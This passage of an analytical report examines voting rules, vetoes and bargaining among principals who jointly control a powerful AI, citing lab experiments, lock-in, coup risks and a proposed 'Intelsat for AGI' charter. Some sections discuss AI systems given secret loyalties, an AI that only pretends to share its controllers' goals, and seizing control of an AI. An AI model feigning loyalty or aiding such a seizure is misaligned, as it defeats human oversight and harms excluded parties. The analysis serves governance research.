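In the first version of the upgrade, the principals gain 20 between them. The principal that values the upgrade at 10 would pay 8 and gain 2. But it can refuse to vote for the plan unless the others pay it 9 instead. They would then pay 109 altogether for an upgrade worth 110 to them, which is still better than not having it. The holdout would gain 19 of the 20.

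Every other principal can make the same threat. If all five demand 19, their demands total 95, but only 20 is available. The upgrade may then fail, even though everyone could have gained from it. Under a majority rule, the others could leave out anyone who demanded too much.

The principal that loses least by waiting gets the best terms. Baron and Ferejohn's model, in which a randomly chosen principal makes each proposal, shows this if the principals differ in how much they lose from delay. Suppose three principals must agree unanimously. Let v be a principal's expected share, and c the fraction of its value that the share loses with each round of delay.

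1. A principal accepts any offer of at least (1 − c)v, because that is what waiting for the next round is worth to it. This is its price.
2. A proposer pays the other two their prices. It keeps its own price plus a remainder R, which is what is left after subtracting all three prices from the benefit. R is the same whoever proposes.
3. Each principal proposes a third of the time, so its expected share is v = (1 − c)v + R/3.
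4. Therefore cv = R/3, which is the same number for everyone.

A principal's expected share is thus inversely proportional to what it loses from each round of delay. If A loses 2 percent per round, B 4 percent and C 8 percent, A can expect 57 percent of the benefit, B 29 percent and C 14 percent. As a principal's loss from delay approaches zero, its share approaches the whole.

In a consortium, the patient principal might be a state with a strong AI of its own, the company that keeps selling access to the current version while the others argue, or a principal that would be happy to see the project fail.

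In this model the first proposal always passes, because everyone knows how much everyone else loses from delay. Real principals would have to guess, and each would have a reason to seem more patient than it is. The easiest way to seem patient is to reject some offers, and the resulting delay would lose some of the benefit they are trying to divide.

### Unanimity in the laboratory

Miller and Vanberg tested whether people bargain harder under unanimity. They had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three, and the money shrank by a tenth after each failed round. Half the sessions required two votes to pass a proposal, and the other half required all three. Under majority rule, 87 percent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70 percent under unanimity.

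Some of this gap would exist even if each person voted the same way under both rules, since three people agree less often than two. But individuals also voted differently. In theory, a student who rejects an offer can expect about 30 percent of the original money. Students rejected 64 percent of offers at that level under unanimity and 48 percent under majority rule. Rejection rates did not differ significantly for more generous offers. Miller and Vanberg suggest that someone who rejects an offer under majority rule risks getting nothing next time, while a person with a veto does not.

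Holding out earned the students very little. In the 22 cases under unanimity where a student's "no" counted, the rejected offers averaged 28 percent, and the same students were offered 32 percent on average in the next round. By then a tenth of the money was gone, so 32 percent of what remained was worth about 29 percent of the original sum, and the other two lost more than the holdout gained.

Unanimity did protect people. Almost every proposal under unanimity gave each student at least 30 percent, while more than three quarters of the majority-rule proposals in the last ten periods left one student with nothing. The experiment was small, and Miller and Vanberg acknowledge that they may overstate the statistical significance of the difference in passage rates because their test treats votes by the same student as independent.

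Buchanan and Tullock also expected the cost of unanimity to rise more steeply in large groups. In a later experiment, reported in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups and that unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in groups of both sizes. But the extra delay from unanimity was no greater in the larger groups.

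Talking can remove most of the delay. In *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, Agranov and Tergiman (2018) had 155 UCLA students bargain in groups of five. Each group divided 250 tokens, and the total shrank by a fifth after every failed vote. In some sessions, students could message the whole group or chosen members before the proposer made an offer. An equal share was 50 tokens, but the theory predicts that the proposer will take 90 and give the others 40 each.

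| | No messages, first game | No messages, last five games | Messages, first game | Messages, last five games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposals that failed | 6% | 44% | 13% | 7% |
| Share of the money that groups kept | 98% | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Average share the proposer asked for | 57 | 68 | 54 | 51 |
| Proposals for an exactly equal split | 44% | 7.5% | 80% | 88% |

Under unanimity without messages, the students learned to hold out. Proposers asked for more as the session went on, and more of their proposals failed. With messages, nearly everyone agreed on equal shares. The students wrote mostly to the whole group, and 80 percent of their relevant conversations in the last five games included appeals to fairness. Under majority rule, messages had the opposite effect, because members used them to compete for a place in the coalition.

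This gives a consortium that needs unanimity good reason to negotiate in the open, though probably less than the table suggests. The five students were in identical positions, so an equal split was the obvious fair answer. Principals that supplied different amounts of money, chips and data may each propose a different standard of fairness, usually one that favors them. The students also lost nothing by talking. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of discussion increased the chance that the game would end without a deal, and groups under unanimity talked longer than groups under majority rule.

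### Parliaments and international organizations

The best-known unanimity rule in a legislature is the *liberum veto* of Poland–Lithuania. From 1652, a single deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could end a session by objecting, which also cancelled everything the session had passed. Deputies used it so often in the first half of the eighteenth century that the Sejm passed hardly any laws. Russia and Prussia, which preferred a weak neighbor, found that they could paralyze the state by paying one deputy. The Constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

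Poland–Lithuania's collapse exposes a risk of unanimity that Buchanan and Tullock's curves leave out, because outsiders can buy votes too. It doesn't prove that unanimity destroys states, since Poland–Lithuania had many other problems. When a group of n members needs q votes to act, an outsider can block every decision by winning over n − q + 1 members. In a consortium of nine, that is five members under simple majority rule, three with a quota of seven and only one under unanimity. Under unanimity, a rival state that wants to stop a shared AI would need to bribe, threaten or hack just one principal.

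Polish nobles could get around the veto by forming a *confederation*, a temporary league whose sessions decided by majority. The Sejm that passed the 1791 constitution was one such session.

States today often accept rules short of unanimity, but less often where the stakes are high. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) summarizes figures from the political scientists Blake and Payton, who studied about 300 organizations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45 percent used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting. Small organizations and those concerned with security were more likely to use unanimity. The founders' level of democracy made no significant difference. (Forethought, a research organization, describes its overview as a rough note, much of it drawn from conversations with language models.)

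We can't tell from these figures which rule works best, because states chose the rules themselves. An alliance may require unanimity, even if that slows its decisions, because its members would not have joined otherwise. The history in Forethought's overview fits this explanation. Early international organizations required unanimity because states thought anything less would violate their sovereignty. In the nineteenth century, technical unions adopted majority voting because their powers were narrow and states risked little by being outvoted.

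Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, explain the choice of voting rule with much the same two costs as Buchanan and Tullock. They call the harm of being outvoted the cost of exploitation. They expect states with similar interests to accept lower quotas, because a majority then has less reason to exploit the rest. They find every major voting system unsatisfactory, and blame the difficulty of designing one more than the selfishness of great powers. They suggest *quadratic voting*, in which members buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number they buy. A member can then win on the issues it cares about most without having a veto over the others, though they concede that the idea may be too unusual to adopt soon.

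A right to leave can partly replace a veto. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organizations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted votes than where they decide unanimously. They argue that weak states treat exit as insurance against later changes in policy. With a shared AI, a principal that leaves loses its vote and gets no such protection unless it can take a copy of the weights or stop the others from using theirs.

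### Halting, patching and changing the objective

The harm from delay depends mainly on what a shared AI does while its principals argue. If they are discussing a new objective, the AI keeps working under the old one. Ten weeks of talks instead of three may be a nuisance, but everybody has already lived with the old objective for some time.

Waiting can even be an advantage. Suppose three principals can divide an AI's benefits now, when they are worth 100, or next year, when further work will have made them worth 140. If they wait, each can expect about 47. Under a 2-of-3 rule, today's proposer can offer one partner 47 and keep 53, so those two settle at once and the group loses the extra 40. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to offer 47 to each of the others and keep only 6, so it prefers to wait. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2024) reports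 a laboratory experiment on this kind of bargaining. Its results support the prediction that majorities can settle too early, while unanimity avoids this mistake.

By contrast, if halting a malfunctioning AI takes every principal's consent, the AI keeps running until the last one agrees, and whoever suffers least from the malfunction has the strongest bargaining position. Suppose two principals lose half of what they are bargaining over with each day of delay, while the third loses only 1 percent. By the formula above, the third can expect to get 96 percent of it.

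The obvious remedy is to let a small number of principals halt the AI. The number matters because principals can be wrong. Suppose that each of nine principals has a 60 percent chance of recognizing a real danger, and a 2 percent chance of seeing a danger in any month when none exists. If they judge independently, different quotas have these results:

| Votes needed to halt, out of 9 | Chance of a needless halt, per month | Chance of halting in a real danger |
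|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 97.5% |
| 5 | Almost zero | 73% |
| 9 | Almost zero | 1% |

Requiring two or three votes to stop the AI looks much better than requiring one, and even more so than requiring five. In practice the principals would probably read the same monitoring reports, so they would make the same mistakes, and the differences between the rows would be smaller. Requiring at least two votes also makes it harder for one principal to stop the AI just to extract a concession.

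If restarting the AI needs unanimity, a principal who can halt it may also be able to keep it off and demand payment for agreeing to a restart. A charter could prevent this by making each halt lapse after, say, three days unless five principals vote to extend it. The principals would then need to be confident that five of them could recognize a real danger within three days.

A patch is harder to classify. Delaying a security fix helps attackers, but a patch also changes the AI, and a majority could use an "urgent repair" to change its objective. One compromise is to let five principals install a patch for a month and require seven to make it permanent. This protects the objective in the long run, but a blocking coalition of three could bring back the flaw by letting the patch expire, or demand payment not to.

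### Easier to block than to act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, built a similar imbalance into a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", and acts only where these idealized wishes agree. It also weighs how strong and clear the wishes are, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent.

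Yudkowsky writes that "it should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence", so preventing a narrow range of futures should take less consensus than steering humanity into one. The AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and should "listen carefully for 'no'". He gives the example of a prediction that people in the distant future will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. The prediction would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should not guess, and may suspend itself or shut down.

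Yudkowsky's asymmetry between refusal and approval comes from uncertainty about what people would want, not distrust of majorities, and it gives nobody a veto. Under a quota of eight out of nine, any two members can block any change, whereas Yudkowsky makes refusal easy only when it rules out a narrow range of outcomes. Saying "no" to everything except one outcome amounts to saying "yes" to that outcome, so it needs broad agreement. In a consortium, this rule would let a few principals forbid a specific use of the AI, such as designing a weapon, but not block every objective except their own.

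Blocking an agreement is safe only when the outcome without one is tolerable. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) objects to a later version of the proposal because of what happens when that outcome is intolerable. In this version, delegates for every living person bargain over what the AI will do. They must negotiate as if a lottery would decide the vote, giving even an option with 1 percent of the votes some chance of winning.

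Suppose 1 percent of the delegates represent fanatics who want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. They would accept a milder punishment for everyone else if it were certain. The numbers below are invented, but the argument is Cederborg's.

| Outcome | Value to the majority | Value to the fanatics |
|---|---|---|
| What the majority wants | 0 | 0 |
| Mild punishment | −50 | 10 |
| Maximum punishment | −10,000 | 100 |

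If there is no deal and the lottery gives the fanatics a 1 percent chance of winning, the majority's expected payoff is −100 and the fanatics' is 1. Both sides prefer a mild punishment for certain, so 99 percent of the delegates vote to have their own people punished. If the worst punishment were ten times as bad, the majority would accept anything better than −1,000, so the majority concedes more when the fanatics want to do more harm.

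Fanatics who would carry out their threats can gain as a holdout does, even without a veto, because what they can demand for their consent depends on how much the others would suffer without it. The same could happen with a shared AI if a breakdown in talks left every principal free to use a copy of it as they liked. The principal most willing to use its copy for an attack would then get the best terms. A charter can weaken this threat by fixing a default that no principal can make worse, such as suspending the AI under outside supervision.

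Cederborg's objection does not apply directly to Yudkowsky's 2004 text, which has no lottery or bargaining delegates. Under that proposal, strong opposition from 99 percent of people would easily defeat a wish to punish them. Cederborg also claims more broadly that under any AI that does what a group wants, an individual has no meaningful say over what the group wants done to them. This does apply to the 2004 text, since one person's "no" might not stop everyone else.

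The post proposes a narrow veto. The AI would ignore any preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics would then have nothing to threaten with. This rule would be much harder to apply to states, because it is less clear which preferences are "about" which state. Almost any military or economic use of a powerful AI affects a rival, so reading "about" broadly would give every state a veto over nearly everything.

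### Narrower vetoes

Many organizations, including several in Forethought's overview, limit vetoes to listed subjects. The Council of the European Union decides most matters by a qualified majority but requires unanimity on tax and security. The International Seabed Authority's council requires unanimity on how to distribute the benefits of deep-sea mining. ITER, the international fusion project, generally uses weighted votes but requires unanimity on its budget, new members and amendments. A consortium could similarly require unanimity to change how the AI's benefits are divided and seven votes out of nine to change the AI's objective. The division would then be stable, and so would the objective if the principals disagree in at most three dimensions.

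Requiring unanimity on some subjects and a majority on others works only if somebody can settle which rule applies to a proposal. If a majority can decide that a rule about whose requests the AI answers first is a technical matter, the veto on dividing benefits protects nobody, so the charter needs an independent arbiter or very precise definitions. A principal can also use a veto on one subject to gain on another. For example, a principal that can block new members may refuse an applicant whom everyone wants until the others grant it more computing time.

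Other charters let a veto expire. Intelsat, the satellite consortium, lowered one of its voting thresholds after 60 days. An expiring veto limits what a holdout can demand, because the others can wait. Suppose a decision is worth 100 to them and loses 2 percent of its value each week. They could lose the full 100 to a permanent veto but only about 8 to a four-week veto, so they would pay no more than about 8 to avoid the delay. If the decision loses half its value each week, they would lose about 94 in four weeks, and the temporary veto is almost as powerful as a permanent one. Expiring vetoes therefore suit changes to the AI's objective much better than urgent patches.

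A third possibility is a veto that the other principals can override. Suppose five votes out of nine are enough if A is among them, but the other eight can act without A if they all agree. A is then no longer a veto player, so no division of the benefits is stable.

The guarantee of a stable objective doesn't improve either. Two winning coalitions of A and four others can have only A in common, and the other eight principals can win without A. These three coalitions have no common member, so the Nakamura number is 3, the same as under simple majority rule. A gains some protection in practice, because eight principals will agree less often than five, but the consortium still has no guarantee of a stable objective once the principals disagree in two dimensions.

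If all nine principals have a veto that the other eight can override, the rule is equivalent to a quota of eight. A stable objective then exists in up to seven dimensions, and no single principal can hold out or sell the power to block. Two principals acting together still can, and dividing the benefits would still need a separate rule.

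## What if the first winning coalition can make its control permanent?

In the first example, C could win B back with a better offer only because the two of them could still take the AI away from A. A majority that seizes a company or a government depends on staff, courts and soldiers, who may later follow a new majority. An AI could enforce its controllers' wishes itself. If A and B made it obey only the two of them, B and C could still outvote A, but their vote would not change who controls the AI. A state in which nobody can displace the coalition in control is called *lock-in*.

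### Open, costly and permanent control

Suppose ousting the coalition in control destroys a fraction r of the AI's benefit, perhaps because the new coalition has to retrain the AI or rebuild a data centre. Whether C can still bid for B depends on the size of r.

If r is 0, control can still change hands, and the cycle of offers can continue as before. If r is 0.2, B and C can get 0.8 by ousting A. C can offer B 0.55, which is more than B's current half, and keep 0.25. If r is 0.5, B and C can get only a half between them. B already has that much, so C cannot offer B more and cannot break up A and B's coalition, even though another vote is allowed.

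In an earlier section, every takeover destroyed the same share of the value, and a loss of a third was enough to protect an equal split. But the first takeover may destroy much less than reversing it would. A and B may lose almost nothing by copying the AI's weights, while C and B would have to recover the AI from a principal that has had time to prepare. If the first takeover destroys nothing and a reversal destroys half of the value, the principals can leave the equal split but can't get back to it.

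A high quota makes a takeover harder to reverse. Suppose nine principals share an AI, and a coalition just large enough to win has taken the whole benefit and divided it equally among its members. To reverse the takeover, the excluded principals must win over enough of those members to reach the quota.

| Votes needed, out of 9 | Principals excluded | Members they must win over | What those members already hold | Reversal cost that makes the takeover safe |
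|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 80% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 5/7 | 29% |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 7/8 | 12.5% |

Eight principals are harder to assemble than five, but once they have acted, a small cost of reversal is enough to protect them.

If A and B take permanent control, no offer from C can undo it. A and B are then in a two-player game where each has a veto, so every split of the benefit between them is in the core. Lock-in ends the instability by creating these vetoes after the takeover. Before the takeover, the core is still empty, but the principals have only one chance to form a winning coalition.

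### Could control of an AI be permanent?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI with roughly the full range of human abilities (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely, by building AI systems that keep upholding them. Human institutions have no equivalent, because officials retire and their successors may want something else.

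Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, add two limits on permanent control. If the people who seize power control only one state, other states could prevent lock-in, unless a treaty against interference was itself locked in. Lock-in also requires that the AI have the goals its controllers think it has. If it only pretends to, they may win power with its help and later lose power to it. A coalition that can't verify its AI's loyalty therefore can't count on keeping control, though its defeat might not help the excluded principals.

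Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how lock-in could happen on the largest scale, with the first project to build AGI becoming a de facto world government:

1. The project has to decide whose instructions its AGI will follow, and the most obvious choice is its own governing board.
2. If AI then speeds up AI research enough, the project soon has systems far more capable than any human.
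3. With these it could automate most of the economy, build an army quickly, disarm other powers and stop rivals from developing similar systems.

At that point, the board decides what happens next, including whether anyone else gets a say. Forethought calls this speculative and describes its note as work in progress. The argument depends on AI progress being very fast, lasting a long time and requiring little from anyone outside the project, and Forethought doesn't claim to know whether any of these conditions will hold.

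Other countries might force a single government to share its AI by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. Forethought thinks this is less likely to work against a consortium of governments, which would have more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain. But few outsiders could then reverse a takeover by some of the consortium's own members. Forethought still prefers several governments to one, because the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. That protection lasts only while their votes still affect the AI.

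### The race to be in the first coalition

If the first winning coalition keeps control forever, each principal is under pressure to join it, even on poor terms. Suppose, for example, that a principal's satisfaction is the square root of its share of the benefit. A quarter of the benefit then gives it half as much satisfaction as the whole, so the first gains matter most and the principal dislikes gambling with them.

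In a three-principal version of Baron and Ferejohn's model, a randomly chosen proposer suggests a division, which needs two votes to pass. Delay does not reduce the value of a share, and the first division to pass is permanent.

1. The proposer offers one partner a share s, keeps 1 − s and gives the third principal nothing.
2. Everyone is equally likely to be in each position, so a principal's average satisfaction before the proposer is chosen is (√(1 − s) + √s)/3.
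3. A partner can refuse and return to that starting position, so the smallest offer it accepts satisfies √s = (√(1 − s) + √s)/3.
4. This simplifies to 4s = 1 − s, so s is one fifth.

The proposer keeps 80 percent, which leaves its partner 20 percent. When satisfaction in the same model was measured by the share itself, the partner got a third. The partner accepts less here because it fears that refusing could leave it with nothing permanently.

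### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The three principals could avoid the race by binding the AI to an equal split in advance. Each would get a third for certain, which gives a satisfaction of √(1/3), or 0.577. If they race instead and the winning pair shares equally, each has a two-thirds chance of half the benefit and a one-third chance of nothing, which gives an average satisfaction of 2/3 × √(1/2), or 0.471. All three therefore prefer the binding agreement.

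The table compares this race with worse ones. Its last column gives the guaranteed share that a principal would value as much as taking part in the race.

| What each principal faces | Average satisfaction | Guaranteed share worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed equal split | 0.577 | 33.3% |
| A race won by a pair that shares equally | 0.471 | 22.2% |
| A race won by a pair whose proposer keeps 80% | 0.447 | 20.0% |
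| A race won by one principal alone | 0.333 | 11.1% |

Three guaranteed shares of 22.2 percent add up to two thirds of the benefit, so the principals could spend up to the remaining third on making the agreement binding and be no worse off than in the race that a pair wins. With nine principals and five votes needed, an equal split gives each a satisfaction of 0.333 and a race gives 0.248, so they could spend up to four ninths.

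These numbers depend on the principals' dislike of risk. If satisfaction is proportional to the share, the equal split and the race are both worth one third. If it rises with the square of the share, the equal split is worth 0.111 and the race 0.167, so all three prefer to race. A state that cared mainly about dominating others might have such preferences, since half of the control over a decisive weapon could be worth far more to it than a third.

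The agreement also needs uncertainty about who will win. A principal prefers the equal split only if it thinks its chance of being in the winning pair is below about 82 percent. Suppose A's chance is 90 percent, B's is 60 and C's is 50. A would refuse an equal split, but the three could still agree on 45 percent for A, 30 for B and 25 for C. Each would receive for certain what the race would give it on average, which anyone who dislikes risk would prefer to racing. Such a division exists as long as there is any doubt about who will win, but if everyone knows that A and B will win, A and B have nothing to gain from a deal with C.

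Finally, the commitment must take effect before the winners know who they are and remain binding after they find out. Once A and B see that they can form the winning pair, each prefers a half to a third and would vote to cancel the agreement. A clause that two of the three can amend is therefore useless. A later section discusses whether technical controls could stop A and B from simply seizing the AI.

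The remedy, like the threat, relies on lock-in. If nobody can turn the AI away from an equal split, the principals may be unable to correct a split that proves foolish. Forethought recommends that a multinational AGI project start under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, because people will design a better one after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. But by the renegotiation date, the principals may know who is strongest, which would remove the uncertainty that made agreement possible. If any pair could then dictate the new terms, the time limit would only postpone the race. A safer version would keep the equal split in force until all three agreed to replace it.

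### What a majority can get without a vote

A coalition might also break the charter and compete for power directly. Jessica Taylor's post *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* models such a contest. Each player chooses an action, and the actions together determine each player's share of power. Shares are never negative and add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so nobody starts with an advantage.

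Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can get at least that fraction of the power on average if it knows the other side's strategy. The coalition does this by copying that strategy. For example, if six of nine players form a coalition against the other three, the six can split into two teams of three, each of which independently uses the opponents' strategy. All three teams are then in the same position, so each gets a third of the power on average and the coalition gets two thirds.

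By the same method, five players out of nine can secure a half, seven can secure three quarters and eight can secure eight ninths. No coalition here secures more than its proportional share. Two principals out of three can secure two thirds, which the equal split already gives them, so this theorem doesn't give A and B a reason to attack C.

Taylor's other theorem shows that some symmetric games do give them a reason. Suppose each of three players picks a number from 1 to 100, and those who picked the most popular number divide all the power equally. A and B secretly agree on a random number. C has a 1 in 100 chance of matching it and getting a third of the power, so C's average share is 1/300. With enough numbers to choose from, any majority can get as close to all the power as it likes. A and B win because they share a secret, as they would if they replaced the AI's access keys and didn't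 tell C.

Copying is harder outside the model. Taylor points out that the best way to gain resources depends on where a player is and what it has. A state without chip factories can't copy a rival that has them.

### A takeover by one person

Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about one person or a small group taking control, and much less about a majority doing so. They expect the danger to come chiefly from the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, once AI surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as cyberattacks, weapons design and strategy. A group this small couldn't win a vote on a shared AI, but it might be able to take control without one.

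Dictators have always depended on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence in three ways. An institution's leaders could replace its human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Somebody inside an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems would build into their successors. A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. In a consortium, the principal that runs the data centre or trains the next version would have the best opportunities to do these things, whatever the charter says about votes. A small force may be enough, since a few battalions have carried out successful coups by keeping the rest of the army from intervening.

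This also makes a place in the first coalition less secure. Davidson and colleagues note that a coup leader could replace even close allies with AI afterward. Coalition members can also lose their place through voting. Suppose five of nine principals take over and then decide by majority. Three of them can expel the other two, and two of those three can expel the third. The process stops there, because neither of the last two can outvote the other. If chance determines each coalition, a principal has a 5/9 chance of being in the first one but only a 2/9 chance of being in the last. A member of the first coalition therefore needs protection from its partners as well as from outsiders.

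Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, adopting security measures that bind even senior executives, and giving several independent parties access to the most capable systems. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argue that one person can't remove all of them alone, and that leaders may never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity.

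They also argue that "from behind the veil of ignorance" even the most powerful leaders should want strong protections. This is Buchanan and Tullock's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's future position, which also underlies the equal split above. But real leaders know their position. If satisfaction is the square root of one's share, a leader who expected a better than 58 percent chance of taking everything would reject a guaranteed third. The argument is therefore strongest while no one is close to a decisive lead, and audits and shared access may help prolong that period.

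### Does turnover protect the losers?

Some political scientists see the instability of majority rule as an advantage. Pluralist theories of democracy hold that a country is more stable when people's allegiances cut across one another, so that opponents on one issue are allies on the next. Voting theorists find that the same pattern of preferences produces cycles. Miller (1983) compares the two traditions in *Pluralism and Social Choice* and concludes that unstable decisions may help keep the political system stable, because people who lose a vote can hope to win later and so have a reason to keep accepting the rules.

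Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, makes part of this precise. A *permanent winner* belongs to every majority that prefers one option to another, and a *permanent loser* belongs to none. If there is a permanent winner, the majority's preferences match that voter's, and one voter's preferences don't form a cycle. If there is a permanent loser, the majority's preferences are the exact reverse of that voter's, so they don't form a cycle either. When there is a cycle, then, nobody always wins or always loses. In the first example's cycle of three divisions, A, B and C each voted for the change twice and against it once.

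If the principals can add up their gains over time, turnover can be nearly as good as a guaranteed equal split. Suppose the AI's benefit arrives in equal instalments, and a new randomly chosen pair divides each one equally. With square-root satisfaction from the total, each principal can expect:

| Instalments, each with a new vote | Chance of getting nothing at all | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
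| 1 | 33% | 0.471 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.536 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.557 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.573 |

The first row is lock-in, where one vote settles everything. After ten votes, the average is very close to the 0.577 from a guaranteed equal split. Turnover protects the principals less if they can't save, since a year without computing time may do damage that a good year later doesn't repair.

Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, rejects Miller's defence with a dilemma. If voting can lead to any outcome, any minority can win eventually, but the outcomes are arbitrary and often contrary to what most people want. Mackie thinks this would cause more discontent than the losers' hope of winning later would relieve. If outcomes stay near the center, as the uncovered set suggests, hardly any minority with unusual views gets its way. Mackie adds that coalitions can change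 without a cycle. In a symmetrical group of five, like the one that illustrated Plott's condition, the middle voter can form six majorities with two of the others, and all six choose the middle voter's ideal.

This objection is stronger for objectives than for benefits. Mackie acknowledges that in a pure contest over money, the uncovered set is about as large as the set of all possible divisions, so turnover could bring an excluded principal back in. He also expects cycles to be rare or trivial in large electorates, but that offers little reassurance to a consortium of three or nine members.

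Neither side of this debate considers a vote that ends all later votes. Miller's 1992 result concerns only preferences, and its definitions do not include differences in power. After lock-in, B and C may still prefer another division to the one in force, so the cycle remains and nobody is a permanent loser in Miller's sense. But C gets nothing, and no later majority can change that. C can no longer hope to win next time, and that hope was the loser's reason for accepting the rules.

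In *Metapreferences and reasons for stability*, Grofman and Uhlaner distinguish *outcome stability*, where people accept decisions as binding, from *system stability*, where they are willing to accept the basic rules. Lock-in guarantees neither, since it makes a decision last whether or not anyone accepts it.

The prospect of permanent control affects the principals before the deciding vote. Suppose the benefit arrives in ten annual instalments, and everyone knows that the pair that wins the third vote can keep control. That pair will divide the last eight instalments, and average satisfaction falls from 0.573 to 0.535. The principal left out gets at most a tenth of the total, even if it was in both earlier coalitions. If C expects to lose the third vote, it has good reason to withdraw its chips or halt the AI in the second year, while it still can.

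## Who would hold a veto under actual and proposed rules for shared AI?

The proposed rules for an international AI project would usually give a veto only to the United States. AI companies divide control in less obvious ways, because different groups decide different things.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete proposal is an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite consortium. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the membership and votes and includes a plain-English draft treaty. Forethought calls the note work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The proposal aims to give other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States makes the everyday ones, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

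The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Votes follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, such as those that stop training frontier models | 10% |
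| Other countries, companies and individuals, who buy their shares in stages | 23% |

Companies and individuals receive profits but no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make or block them alone.

Major decisions, including the AI's objective and when to deploy it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Only the United States has a veto, because everyone else together has just 48 percent of the votes. Any other country would need more than a third of the votes to block a decision alone, and even one that bought all 23 points on sale would leave the others with 77. Nor could another founder block a decision by withholding its agreement, since six of the other eight could still agree.

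The nine founders together hold 67 percent of the votes, barely more than two thirds, so they can pass a major decision on their own if they all agree. The other countries together hold at most 33 percent, just too little to block one.

Any four of the smaller founders can also block a major decision, because only five founders would be left. If four of them agreed always to vote together, they would hold a second veto. The United States could break that pact by winning over one member, but it would have to win over five if all eight joined. Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition before talks with the United States begin, and this difference is a good reason to make that coalition as large as possible.

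The core is the same for ordinary and major decisions. If either rule governed the division of the AI's benefits, the only stable division would give the United States everything. Unlike an ordinary decision, a major one requires the United States to have at least five partners. In experiments, a lone veto player had to pay partners for their votes, and its share grew over many rounds. Needing more partners may slow this growth, but the theory doesn't suggest that it would stop.

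In a major decision about the AI's objective, however, the United States can keep the current objective if it likes that one best, but it can't impose a new one by itself. Much then depends on the first objective, and therefore on which company trains the AI. The choice of company is on the draft treaty's list of major decisions, so the other founders would at least have a say in it.

The allocation of computing time is not on that list, although it could be one of the most valuable benefits to divide. The United States could presumably settle it by simple majority. A change to the objective is major only if it is "fundamental", and the proposal does not name anyone to decide whether a change meets that test. If that question counts as an ordinary decision, the United States can decide it alone.

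### What happens when companies buy the shares

The proposal does not specify whether "two thirds" refers to all equity or only to equity that carries votes. Counting only voting shares changes the result. The percentages below are based on voting shares only and were calculated for this report, not taken from Forethought.

| Who buys the 23%, and who votes | Equity that votes | US share of votes | Two thirds alone? |
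|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it, and all countries vote | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Countries buy all of it, but the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Companies buy all of it | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies buy all of it, and the 10% carries no votes | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The second and fourth rows are plausible because Forethought lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, so countries that are merely in good standing would not have it. If unsold shares don't count, the third row also describes the project's first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23 percent.

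This result depends on whether companies or other countries buy the 23 points. With the 10 percent voting, the United States would reach two thirds alone only if companies bought at least 22 of them.

If the United States held 67.5 percent of the votes, the founders' condition would still restrain it, because it would need five other founders to agree. But that condition appears only in Forethought's summary of the proposal. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, so the United States could make all of them alone. It could amend the treaty and remove the constraints meant to keep the AI from being loyal to a single country.

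The omission is probably an oversight. The treaty could easily fix it by including the founders' condition and setting the threshold at two thirds of all equity, whoever holds it. The United States would then always need another 14.7 percentage points. If companies had bought the whole 23 percent, those points would have to come from the 25 that other countries hold.

### Intelsat, the IMF and the Security Council

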